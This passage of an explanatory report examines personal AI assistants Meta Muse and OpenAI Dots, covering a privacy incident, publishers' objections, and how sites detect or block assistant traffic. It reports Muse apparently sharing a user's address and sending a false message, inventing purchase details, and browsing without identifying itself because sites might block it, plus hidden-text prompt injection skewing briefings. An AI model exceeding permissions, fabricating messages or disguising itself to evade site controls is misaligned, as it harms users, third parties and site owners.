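Meta investigated and contacted Robb. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the company had looked into similar reports and repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions (IT之家, *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易*, 2026). At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions (Sood, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026). A few days later, *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi* (Jumali, 2026) attributed the case to a misinterpreted permission setting.

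That explanation fits what Meta has said about Sentinel. If Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse handle his Marketplace messages, Sentinel could have found a matching permission and let the address through. Sentinel would then have worked as designed, and a stranger would still have come to Robb's home. But a permission setting doesn't explain the false message, because agreeing to share an address doesn't cover telling someone that the seller is at home when he isn't.

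On 18 November, six days before Muse reached the UK, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal Meta posts about further problems. According to the posts, Muse had got into encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed to be meant for other people. The posts are good evidence that Meta's staff knew of these failures, but they don't show how common the failures were.

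Encryption might not have protected the messages. It hides a message on its way to the recipient, but the recipient's app has to decrypt the message to display it, and an assistant with access to that app may be able to read it too.

The misdirected chats are more worrying, because Meta gives every user a separate virtual machine to keep people's data apart. They don't prove that one Muse broke into another's machine. A fault in the system that delivers messages could have sent a real chat to the wrong person, or the model could have invented the chat, in which case no one's private conversation was exposed.

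### Wrong or one-sided briefings

The safeguards that Meta and OpenAI have described would not necessarily stop a news briefing that gives the wrong death toll or covers a strike using only the employer's press releases. Sentinel checks what leaves Muse's machine for the internet, and OpenAI's checks apply when a dot is about to act. A news briefing goes only to the user, spends no money and changes no account. The invented purchase information in the Reuters report shows that Muse can get facts wrong even about its own user's shopping.

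Prompt injection can distort a briefing too. Hidden text might tell the model to praise a company or leave out a story. Sentinel checks for outgoing data, and this kind of attack doesn't send any. The hidden text wouldn't have to come from the publisher, because many news pages also carry adverts and reader comments, and anyone can send an email that looks like a newsletter.

Approval doesn't help much if the user is relying on the same faulty information as the assistant. The UT Austin slides list as a common misunderstanding the idea that a permission prompt prevents harm as long as the user sees one. Suppose the nurse's assistant misreads an article and tells her that a strike has cancelled her Friday flight to Lisbon. It offers to book another for £140, and she says yes because the briefing is all she has read about the strike. The assistant asked permission and the payment was secure,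 but she has paid for a flight she didn't need. She could have caught the mistake by opening the original article, if the briefing included a link.

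## What does Press Gazette object to, and who disagrees?

A briefing without links is a problem for publishers as well as readers, because publishers earn money from visits through advertising and new subscriptions. Press Gazette's objection to Muse and Dots goes beyond missing links.

Press Gazette makes five claims: assistants use journalism, the reader gets the benefit inside a messaging app, the publisher gets no money for it, the publisher can't see it happening, and the publisher can't control it. Some could be true and others false. For example, a newspaper with a licensing deal might be paid regularly and still not know which of its articles an assistant had used.

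Press Gazette campaigns as well as reports, under the motto "Fighting for quality news media in the digital age". In July 2026 an edition of its newsletter, *Guardian creates 55 jobs*, said an emerging strategy for publishers was to create as much friction as they can to slow down "the scraping and stealing" of their work. But Press Gazette also covers publishers that want AI systems to read them, and some of the best evidence against its argument comes from its own articles.

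### What would confirm or refute each claim

The best proof that assistants use journalism would be an assistant's activity record, or a publisher's server log, showing that the assistant opened news articles before it wrote a briefing. The claim would look weak if briefings drew mostly on press releases, council websites and weather warnings.

*Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes Michelle Seo, a public relations consultant whose Muse sends her a briefing every morning that combines her agenda with topics from newsletters she follows. Seo first described the routine to *WIRED*. Her account is an example of the use that worries publishers, but people in public relations follow the media more closely than most, so it doesn't show how common this use is.

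Some uses would never appear in a briefing. For example, the nurse's strike alert relies on Portuguese news sites even if it never sends her a message.

**The reader gets the benefit inside the app.** Testing this requires knowing how many people open the original articles after reading a briefing, and how many would have visited the publisher's site without it. A low click rate alone would not be enough evidence, because some of those readers might never have looked at the news otherwise.

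Seo's briefing links to its sources, so Muse can provide links in a news briefing, but readers may ignore them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share of answers that lead to a visit may be much lower, because someone who clicks once a month could truthfully say they click through. The figure also describes a chatbot that people question directly, and they may behave differently with a message that arrives at breakfast.

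Seo said the summaries help her start conversations. For that purpose a summary may be enough, which is Press Gazette's point.

**The publisher gets no money.** Contracts and payment records would show whether this is true, provided they specify whether a deal covers personal AI assistants or only a chatbot's answers. The claim is too strong if applied to AI companies in general. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that some have begun to pay publishers when their work appears in an answer, although large licensing deals with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon seem to be slowing down.

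Paying publishers when their work appears in an answer suits chatbots better than assistants, because an assistant can check a site without showing an answer. Under such a scheme, the Portuguese sites would earn nothing from the week of silent strike checks. Reviewers can also go unpaid. Many earn a commission when a reader buys through a link on their site, but in the robot vacuum test, Pachal found that Muse used reviewers' research and then sent the buyer to shops that don't pay the reviewers.

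**Publishers can't see how assistants use their articles.** A publisher could check whether an assistant visits its site by asking the assistant to read a particular page and then looking for the visit in the server log. If the visitor identified itself as Muse or a dot, the log would show that the assistant had come, but not whether it quoted the article correctly or who read the result. If the assistant worked from a stored copy, one visit by a crawler could supply thousands of briefings.

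In October 2026, chief executives and editors of British news organisations asked the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*. *The Guardian* and *The Sun* have very different politics, so their agreement suggests the concern is widespread in the industry.

**The publisher can't control the use.** "Control" could mean blocking the assistant from an article or influencing what it does with the text. Blocking is easier to test. A publisher can forbid automated visits in robots.txt, ask an assistant about a story no other outlet has covered, and check whether the answer uses the article. To test influence, it could give the assistant instructions, such as to name the newspaper, and count how often the assistant follows them.

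A publisher could pass the blocking test and still lose control of its story, because the assistant may use another outlet's version.

### Buttle's warning about lock-in

Press Gazette published an early version of the argument on 22 May 2025, sixteen months before Muse launched. In the column *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, Buttle (2025) objected to how Google and OpenAI were turning their chatbots into assistants. Google had just announced that Gemini would use people's search histories, and ChatGPT had gained a memory.

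David Buttle's reasoning starts with the AI companies' finances. The models behind chatbots were becoming interchangeable and cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. A company can't easily charge much for something its rivals can copy, so it needs to give customers another reason to stay.

Personal data makes an assistant more useful and harder to leave. An assistant with a record that a dinner guest is vegan can give better restaurant advice, but a user who switches has to supply that information again. Buttle compares this to executives who keep the same human assistant for decades. He also points to phones. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, found that only 8% of recent iPhone buyers had switched from Android, and only 5% of recent Android buyers had switched from an iPhone.

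If people rarely change assistants, a few companies will keep most of the users, and publishers will have very few possible buyers for their journalism. Those buyers could offer "take-it-or-leave-it terms", as Buttle says Google and Meta did in search and social media. He put the share of the top four general-purpose AI applications at about 95%.

Buttle correctly expected assistants to draw on calendars, email and private messages, all of which Muse and Dots can use. Because a dot inherits ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT customers also have a reason to choose OpenAI's assistant over a rival's.

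His prediction about the market is less certain. Muse attracted millions of users in its first weeks, so the established chatbots had not locked everyone in. But lock-in takes time to develop, and someone who would lose little by leaving Muse after three months might lose a lot after three years.

Buttle writes that publishers cannot hold the technology back, and he expects licensing to become a critical source of income. His remedy is to let people move their personal data easily from one AI system to another, much as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. He credits Open Banking, the rules that made it easier to switch current accounts, with the rise of British finance apps such as Monzo and Revolut.

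This might not help publishers as much as he hopes. Easier switching makes AI companies compete for users, but they will compete for good journalism only if users notice the difference it makes. The headline of Reeves's column, that unreliable answers are "good enough" for most people, suggests many don't. Portable data also wouldn't let a newspaper see what an assistant does with its articles.

### The missing readers

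Publishers' loss of visibility and control is the main concern of Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news*, the 2026 article from Columbia University's Tow Center that also described tools for connecting publishers to agents. In the future it describes, people get most of their news through agents, so a publisher's main "readership" might be bots. The publisher would have little say in how AI tools summarised its coverage, and wouldn't know who was reading or how they responded.

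This would matter even to a publisher that received a fair fee. Newsrooms use reading figures to decide which subjects deserve another reporter, and subscription teams use them to work out what people will pay for. If a newspaper's coverage of NHS pay reached 50,000 nurses through their assistants, the newspaper might see only a few automated visits in its log and conclude that nobody was interested.

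More than 75% of news executives in the Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2026* expected agentic apps to have a "large" or "very large" impact on publishers, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

The respondents run news organisations and know their own finances well, but they answered before Muse and Dots existed. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what the industry expects, but weak evidence of what will happen. The 75% also doesn't measure support for Press Gazette's position, because "impact" can be good or bad. An executive who hoped to sell articles to AI companies could have given the same answer as one who feared bankruptcy.

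### Newman's "liquid content"

Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the Reuters Institute, described a different threat at a publishers' conference in London in July 2026. One of his slides read "AI can do what journalists do quicker and better", according to Tobitt (2026) in *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'*.

Newman had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the heatwaves in Britain. It answered in a question-and-answer format, showed warnings from the Met Office, the national weather service, and drew graphs that the user could filter by world region. He also asked about earlier temperature records and how Britain compared with other countries on air conditioning. Newman calls this kind of answer "liquid content", meaning information that AI can put into whatever format suits a particular person. He said people like the convenience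 and called it "a really serious challenge for news media".

A newspaper normally publishes one version of an article for all readers. A personal AI assistant could turn the same facts into a two-line text for a commuter and a chart for a student. The publisher would have to compete with formats it couldn't produce itself, because it doesn't know the individual reader.

Newman's example also shows a gap in Press Gazette's argument. Weather warnings and temperature records come from public bodies, so Claude could have produced much of its answer without any journalism. A newspaper that had planned its own heatwave explainer would still lose readers. Its complaint would then be about competition rather than the use of its work, and payment for the use of articles would not address it.

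Newman said publishers see their future in original and distinctive work. This is sensible advice for the heatwave explainer, which any newsroom could write. It offers less protection to an investigation, because an assistant can summarise the findings once it can read one copy.

### Trust and the publisher's name

Some objections have little to do with money. *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?* (Daudens, 2026) recounts a discussion in Austin, Texas, among Zach Seward of *The New York Times*, Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC and Florent Daudens, one of the two media technologists who promoted the connection tools in Perugia.

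Seward worried that AI answers seem more trustworthy than they should. When a system condenses many sources into one confident reply, the reader can't see where the sources disagreed or which was weakest. Seward also said the technology uses "human metaphors that lean on our natural instinct to trust people". Muse fits this description because a briefing from "Chattiana" arrives in the same kind of message thread as a note from a friend.

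Malinarich expects people to read BBC journalism without knowing that it came from the BBC or what the original story was. They would also miss signals that editors add to a story, such as a label marking it as analysis. The BBC gets most of its income in Britain from the licence fee and carries no advertising there, so lost visits don't cost it advertising revenue at home. But it may find the fee harder to defend if people no longer notice how often they rely on the BBC.

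Daudens has a stake in the answer because his project, Mizal, is testing ways to keep the evidence behind a story visible when an agent delivers the story. Attribution is also the easiest of these demands for Meta and OpenAI to meet, because a briefing could name the BBC beside each item at almost no cost. Paying the BBC or reporting back to it about its readers would require a contract or a new system.

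### Publishers who want assistants as readers

Axios, the American news site, has embraced AI systems as an audience. According to *LLM citation mastery* (Brooker, 2026), its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, gives advice on how to get large language models to cite an article, and thinks Smart Brevity, Axios's terse house style, works best. The company has since gone further with Axios Direct, a feed for AI agents. Abu-Fadel describes the feed as structured, which generally means that labels mark parts such as the headline, date or main fact, so a program doesn't have to identify them from a web page.

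Every, a subscription publication about technology, lets subscribers use agents to reshape its stories for their own needs. This answers the complaint that readers get the benefit elsewhere, because a subscriber who reads an Every story in another form and in another app has already paid for it. The approach depends on having readers who will subscribe, so a free local news site funded by advertising couldn't easily copy it.

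*Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, says the company earns revenue from a version of its website that AI bots can read but human visitors never see. Ponsford (2026) presents this as an advertising business in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*. The idea seems to be that companies will pay a publication that AI systems read and cite, hoping to appear in the systems' answers.

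The Media Leader reports that the arrival of Muse and Dots in Britain left advertisers uncertain about how AI agents will take in marketing material. Readers also face a risk, because an assistant that reduces ten pages to a few sentences could repeat an advertiser's claim without the "sponsored" label that a human visitor to the website can see.

USA Today Co., the American newspaper group, is testing ways to reformat its articles for AI bots because it hopes to attract licensing deals, as Guaglione (2026) reported in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*. The company is investing in future income, whereas Howard says *Time* is already earning some.

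These publishers don't dispute most of Press Gazette's argument. Axios wouldn't build a feed for agents unless it believed that agents use journalism and that many people will read the results outside axios.com. They disagree with Press Gazette about whether publishers can influence the process and earn from it, which depends largely on how much the AI companies need their cooperation. A publisher has something to sell if its structured feed gives an assistant fresher or more reliable news than the open web does. But if the assistant can get nearly the same facts from a free page, the feed mostly saves the AI company work.

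The benefits may also go to only a few publishers. A briefing with six items has room for only a few sources, so advice on how to get cited becomes less useful as more publishers follow it. A weekly newspaper in Yorkshire has fewer staff to build a second website for bots than well-known American publishers such as Axios, *Time* and USA Today Co. AI chatbots also already tend to use official sources instead of local publishers.

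### Have Meta and OpenAI replied?

Neither company appears to have answered Press Gazette's criticism in public. The closest thing to a response is a dispute over Meta's commercial terms, which the company updated in the autumn. Publishers jointly objected to the terms covering Meta's use of their content. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* that Meta postponed the change by a month to explain the terms to publishers and advertisers.

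The episode gives some support to both sides. Meta wrote the terms and publishers had to react to them, much as Buttle feared. But publishers who acted together got a delay, which a single newspaper might not have managed. The delay was meant to allow time for explanation and did not change the terms.

Meta and OpenAI could reasonably defend their products on the grounds that a personal AI assistant works for its user, though they have not made this defence in reply to Press Gazette. If the nurse may open a free article and tell a colleague what it says, she can argue that software acting on her instructions should be able to do the same for her. Buttle's comparison with a human assistant supports this argument, because executives have long asked their staff to read and summarise the papers.

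The comparison with a human assistant is weaker on money and scale. An office whose staff summarise the papers has usually bought them, and an assistant prepares the summary for one boss. Muse serves millions of people, and Meta plans to profit from their purchases. A publisher that offers an article for free expects a person to see the adverts beside it in return, but nobody sees them when a program opens the page in a data centre.

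## Can publishers see or block an assistant that reads their pages?

A publisher's web server logs every request for a page. Each entry gives the time, the page, the network address the request came from and a user-agent string, which is the label a browser or program uses to identify itself. Visitors supply this label themselves and can make it up.

The evidence so far suggests that publishers can recognise Dots more easily than Muse. They can try to block either assistant from their own sites, but they can't stop it from reading copies of their articles elsewhere.

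### Four visits to one article

Suppose a newspaper has published an article on NHS pay. The four log entries below are shortened illustrations with made-up times and addresses.

```
A person
203.0.113.24   07:41:09  /nhs-pay-offer  "Mozilla/5.0 (iPhone ...) Safari/604.1"

A crawler
198.51.100.7   03:12:55  /nhs-pay-offer  "Mozilla/5.0 ... GPTBot/1.4"

A user-triggered fetch
198.51.100.88  06:58:31  /nhs-pay-offer  "Mozilla/5.0 ... ChatGPT-User/1.0"

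An assistant's cloud browser
192.0.2.161    06:59:02  /nhs-pay-offer  "Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/142.0"
               (extra header, often not logged)  Signature-Agent: ChatGPT
```

The person's entry shows a phone browser and an IP address that probably belongs to a home or mobile network. The newspaper learns more once the page loads, because adverts and audience-measuring software run in the reader's browser. If the reader has signed in, the newspaper also knows which subscriber is visiting.

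A visit from GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, shows that OpenAI has copied the article, but not in response to a reader's request. OpenAI may use the copy to help train a model.

ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a user triggers it. The newspaper can therefore tell that somebody's use of ChatGPT led to its article, but not who asked, what they wanted to know or whether the answer used the article.

The cloud browser looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome. Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed this in August 2025 when he inspected a request from ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI tool that could operate a browser before Dots existed. The request also included a header, an extra piece of information, that identified ChatGPT as the sender. Standard server logs usually leave this header out, so a publisher who looks only at the log could count the visit as human.

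Server logs don't always identify the assistant that fetched a page. DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, set up a website solely for a test and asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to fetch one page. The server recorded 16 requests from 12 addresses. None of the requests included the name Grok or xAI, and they were made to look as if they came from ordinary people's browsers.

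### The visitors that OpenAI and Meta declare

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may read. A publisher that wants to keep GPTBot off its whole site writes two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Compliance is voluntary. A program that ignores the file still gets the page unless something else stops it.

OpenAI and Meta both publish lists of the labels their programs use. The last column of the table gives each company's stated policy, which may differ from what its programs do.

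| Label | Company | Purpose | Obeys robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot/1.4 | OpenAI | Collects pages that may train its models | Yes |
| OAI-SearchBot/1.4 | OpenAI | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search results | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User/1.0 | OpenAI | Opens a page because of a user's request | Not necessarily |
| OAI-AdsBot/1.0 | OpenAI | Checks pages that advertisers submit | Not stated |
| meta-externalagent/1.1 | Meta | Collects training data and indexes pages for Meta's products | Yes |
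| meta-webindexer/1.1 | Meta | Improves search results in Meta AI, the company's chatbot | Yes |
| meta-externalads/1.1 | Meta | Improves advertising and other business products | Yes |
| meta-externalfetcher/1.1 | Meta | Opens single links at a user's request; helps to develop and run AI agents | Not necessarily |
| facebookexternalhit/1.1 | Meta | Makes previews of links that people share | Yes, except for some security checks |

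OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a newspaper can refuse GPTBot, the training crawler, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. If it refuses OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, ChatGPT's search answers will leave it out, although a plain link to the site may still appear. Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent for more than one purpose, which makes it harder for a publisher to refuse training alone.

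The exemptions for ChatGPT-User and Meta-ExternalFetcher matter most for personal AI assistants, which visit pages at a user's request. Both companies justify the exemptions by saying that a person started the visit. Until 9 December 2025, however, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that robots.txt covered, according to PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising.

Publishers have more control over the search index than over visits made at a user's request. They can ask OAI-SearchBot not to collect an article in advance, but the same request may not stop ChatGPT-User from opening the article when a user asks for it.

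### Do Muse and Dots identify themselves?

Publishers can identify Dots, at least when it uses its cloud browser. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* that the browser signs its requests so websites can check that they come from ChatGPT. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, labels the browser "dots, OpenAI" for its customers. Two similar companies, Akamai and HUMAN, still use the older name ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's instructions cover how to let the browser in but don't mention robots.txt, so it is unclear whether the browser obeys it.

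A dot may also read an article without this browser, and it must do so when it starts the research itself. The publisher might then see ChatGPT-User instead, or nothing if the search index already held enough of the article.

Meta does not appear to have documented how Muse's browser identifies itself. Meta updated its crawler list on 21 May 2026, more than three months before it launched Muse, and that version doesn't mention the assistant. Muse may use Meta-ExternalFetcher for some visits, since Meta says this program helps AI navigate websites and complete tasks.

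The most direct evidence is a test of Muse that Kevin Gosschalk ran in September for the security company Arkose Labs, described in *Population Two Arrives*. Muse logged in to a United Airlines account through its browser and booked a flight without identifying itself as an AI system. Asked why it doesn't identify itself, Muse replied that there was no standard for doing so, that it was doing nothing malicious and that websites would probably block it if it did.

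Gosschalk points out that the first reason is wrong, because several security companies already check signed requests. He also warns that Muse's answer doesn't reveal why Meta's engineers built it this way, but he thinks Meta's financial incentives favour the same design. Meta benefits when a shop recognises Muse at the checkout and accepts the payment, but gains nothing by identifying Muse on a page where the site might block it. A news article has no checkout, so by this reasoning Meta gains little by identifying Muse to newspapers.

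Arkose sells tools for detecting unidentified agents, and Gosschalk did not test a news site. Meta could also have changed Muse's behaviour since September. Even so, a publisher that doesn't find Muse in its log can't conclude that Muse has never visited.

### How much AI traffic do publishers get?

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, measures visits to the sites that use its service. At the start of 2025, one visitor in 200 was an AI bot, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025). By the second quarter, it was one in 50. Digiday reported one AI visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of the year.

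The reasons for the visits changed too. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that retrieve pages to help answer a question rose by around 33%. Personal AI assistants add to this retrieval traffic.

TollBit also counts how often bots read pages that robots.txt tells them to avoid. These reads made up 13.3% of AI bot visits in the second quarter of 2025 and about 30% in the fourth. For the first half of 2026, TollBit analysed bots from 40 scraping vendors on 3,906 publishers' sites, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The median European site had four times as many AI scrapes as the median North American one, and bots ignored its robots.txt rules more often, though nobody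 seems to know why.

PPC Land, reporting on the same research, says ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI did not necessarily break a promise on all those sites, because TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, including requests from programs whose owners openly say that robots.txt may not apply to them. Its figures are a good measure of how often publishers fail to get what they asked for, but not of how often AI companies break their own rules.

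DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) shows how much Meta was collecting before Muse existed, though DataDome's customers are mostly large businesses rather than news publishers. The report covers more than 400 companies from April to June. Their sites received 17.7 billion requests from AI agents, a term DataDome also uses for crawlers, which was 45% more than in the previous quarter. Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer made 9.1 billion of those requests. Requests from Meta-WebIndexer, which gathers pages for Meta AI's search results, rose by 163%.

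Muse probably searches this index, though that is unconfirmed. If it does, a visit from Meta-WebIndexer may be the only sign of Muse's briefings in a newspaper's server log.

Some of the traffic under Meta's name doesn't come from Meta. In an earlier report on 2026 traffic, DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the Meta-ExternalAgent label, more than for any other AI program. A scraper might use the label to get into sites that allow Meta's crawler.

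*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* quotes Cloudflare's figure that automated systems make 57.5% of all web requests. That is a much higher share than TollBit's one AI visit for every 31 human visits, but the two figures are compatible. Cloudflare counts all automated requests, including those unrelated to AI, while TollBit counts only visits by AI bots that it can recognise.

HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, roughly an eightyfold increase, but from a low starting point. Training crawlers still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

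None of these studies measured visits by Muse or Dots. They also all rely on recognising the visitor, so they probably undercount assistants whose visits look like a person's.

### What happens when a publisher tries to block them

Robots.txt is the cheapest method, but only 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. News publishers probably use such rules more than the average site. The rules can work against GPTBot because OpenAI has agreed to follow them, but they offer little protection against visits that users request.

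A publisher can instead refuse requests from particular network addresses. This doesn't depend on the visitor's cooperation, and OpenAI publishes the addresses that GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User use. It works less well for cloud browsers. DataDome found in 2025 that requests from ChatGPT agent did not come from identifiable addresses. In *OpenAI Use Case*, slides for an internet standards meeting, OpenAI's Eugenio Panero called address lists "brittle and clunky" because they change so often.

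Blocking Muse by IP address could also shut out real readers. Gosschalk saw some of Muse's traffic pass through Fastly, an infrastructure company that carries a great deal of ordinary traffic, and advises websites not to treat Fastly's addresses as a sign of Muse. Assistants that run on the user's own computer are even harder to identify. According to TollBit, requests from Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, appear to come from the user's home and carry Chrome's label.

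**Paywalls** can stop an assistant that has no account if the server holds back the full text. Some send the whole article to the browser and then cover it up, which a program can get around. A paywall doesn't stop an assistant that signs in with its user's password, and the publisher may not notice. Gosschalk explains that Muse takes the password from a separate store, so the website has no typing to analyse, and the login is genuine.

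Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a new tool that shows when a recognised AI assistant has logged in and which account it was acting for. A newspaper could use it to find subscribers who have an assistant read for them. But the tool covers only logins and sign-ups, and an assistant that Cloudflare doesn't recognise looks like ordinary traffic.

**Bot detection** looks for behaviour that seems automated. Akamai found that agents tend to move directly from one point to the next and click, often pausing for two or three seconds between mouse movements while the model computes its next step. Akamai's system also mistook some human visitors for agents, typically those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Many people read news this way, so strict detection could turn away a newspaper's own readers. Gosschalk also found that Muse's clicks and typing looked more human than those of its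 rival Instinct.

### How signed requests work

Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which company's program is visiting. The company creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key on its own website. Its program signs each page request with the private key. The publisher's server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, uses the public key to check the signature.

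*Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, explains that anyone can type "GPTBot" into a user-agent string, but producing OpenAI's signature requires OpenAI's private key. The signature also keeps working when the company changes its network addresses.

The technical rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Its June 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots*, requires each signature to cover the site or page the program is requesting and to include creation and expiry times. These limits make it harder for an impostor to copy a signature and reuse it elsewhere or much later. The signature Willison recorded was valid for one hour.

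A publisher can be confident that a signed request came from a dot, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from a bot that doesn't identify itself. If publishers block all signed requests, they give AI companies a reason to stop signing. British publishers have asked for a law against deceptive bots partly because voluntary identification has this weakness.

Publishers with little money can still use signatures. In July 2026 Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on its free plan, separate settings for search, training and agents. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* puts both ChatGPT-User and AI systems that operate a browser in the agent category. Since 15 September, websites new to Cloudflare have blocked agents by default on pages that show adverts. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further controls for personal agents on 4 November,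 and a publisher can now set a rule for dots alone.

### Copies that a block doesn't reach

All these measures protect only the publisher's own website. If another site has legally republished an article, or rewritten it, an assistant can read that version, and the visit won't appear in the original publisher's log.

A search index creates a similar problem, because the assistant can use text that a crawler collected earlier. Publishers have some control over what OpenAI and Meta collect, because both companies' search crawlers follow robots.txt. But an assistant could also get results from another company's index, and a publisher may want to stay in that index because it brings human readers.

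Newsletters are the hardest to protect. An assistant that reads them in the user's inbox never visits the publisher's site, so robots.txt, address blocks and signatures don't apply. The publisher could send only headlines and links, but this would make the newsletter less useful to human subscribers.

Blocking an assistant's crawlers may achieve little. Press Gazette reported that Perplexity widely cited BBC content even though the BBC blocked its crawlers. Perplexity might have found the material on other sites or in an index, or it might have got past the block. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of changing its user-agent strings and network addresses to hide its crawling from sites that had refused it. Cloudflare sells blocking services, so it has an interest in publicising such behaviour, and its accusation doesn't establish how Perplexity obtained the BBC's articles.

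The finding is about Perplexity's answers, so it doesn't prove that Muse or Dots would do the same. But it does show that to judge whether a block has worked, a publisher has to check the answers as well as whether the blocked crawler has disappeared from its log.

In October 2026, Meta gave notice of terms that would let it collect and reuse content from any publisher with a Facebook or Instagram account, including articles never posted there (Brooker, 2026, *Meta 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief*). Publishers had until 20 November to decide whether to leave. At least two local newspapers, Fjell-Ljom in Norway and McKinley Park News in the United States, announced that they were leaving. The terms cover permission rather than technical access, but a publisher that accepted them would have a weaker case for objecting to the use of its articles.

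### What Amazon could do that a local newspaper can't

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the assistant launched. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). It cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta refused, and that people who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message calling the assistant's access unauthorised. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

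Amazon had used milder measures before. Its robots.txt file already refused Meta's bots in August 2025, Digiday reported. Its conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string and forbid them to imitate people, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. Dots signs its requests, but it might still break this rule if its browser uses the same ordinary Chrome user-agent string that Willison saw. Going to court had not settled the matter either. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity's shopping agent (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

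The block shows that a website can refuse an assistant whose owner won't cooperate, even one that doesn't announce itself. But Amazon has an advantage in recognising Muse because people have to sign in to buy something. It can notice when a customer who has used the same phone for years appears on an unfamiliar computer in a data centre. A newspaper whose articles are free to read has no such history for most of its visitors.

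Muse's users also want to buy things from Amazon, so they notice if Muse can't access the site, and some will blame Meta. But a reader whose assistant can't open the *Yorkshire Post* may still get a briefing that looks complete, because the assistant can use another newspaper or, like the chatbots in the research Waugh reported, the council's website.

Amazon's motives also differ from a newspaper's. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the customer relationship when an AI agent does the shopping. Amazon can offer its own shopping assistant to people who can't use Muse, but a local newspaper can't replace an assistant that also handles its readers' email and travel.

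Smaller publishers have the best chance when they publish something an assistant can't find elsewhere, such as an original investigation, behind a secure paywall. They can also act together. If most newspapers that cover a subject refuse an assistant, its users are more likely to notice the missing coverage. CJR describes one attempt at this, a British-led coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights.

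### Seeing the visit and seeing the answer

Even if a publisher can identify the assistant behind a visit, it can't tell from the visit what the assistant told its user. The nurse's dot might open an article on NHS pay and leave it out of her briefing because another source was clearer, or it might use the article and get the pay offer wrong, and the publisher's log entry would be the same.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites used to deal with each visitor's own browser but now see an intermediary that acts for many people. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, although its members are still unnamed. Better identification could help a website stop one abusive account without blocking everyone who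 uses the same assistant, but it would not give a newspaper a copy of the briefing.

To know when an assistant uses their articles, publishers need information from the AI company. Cloudflare announced on its blog that it is testing Pay Per Use, a system in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content. This is closer to what publishers want because it covers use rather than visits. However, it works only for AI companies that join, and publishers have to trust their reports. A record of use also doesn't show whether the assistant's summary was accurate.

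Publishers could learn more from a direct connection. If an assistant requested articles through a publisher's own MCP service, the publisher could see what it was looking for. CJR suggests that such requests could reveal subjects on which people want reliable information and can't find it, which would help editors decide what to cover. For example, the publisher might learn that hundreds of assistants had requested articles about night-shift pay for nurses, without learning who the nurses were.

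Licensing deals don't necessarily provide this information. Florent Daudens told publishers in Perugia that a one-off deal with OpenAI would give them no "signals from the demand".

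## Do publishers lose readers and money, and does anyone pay them?

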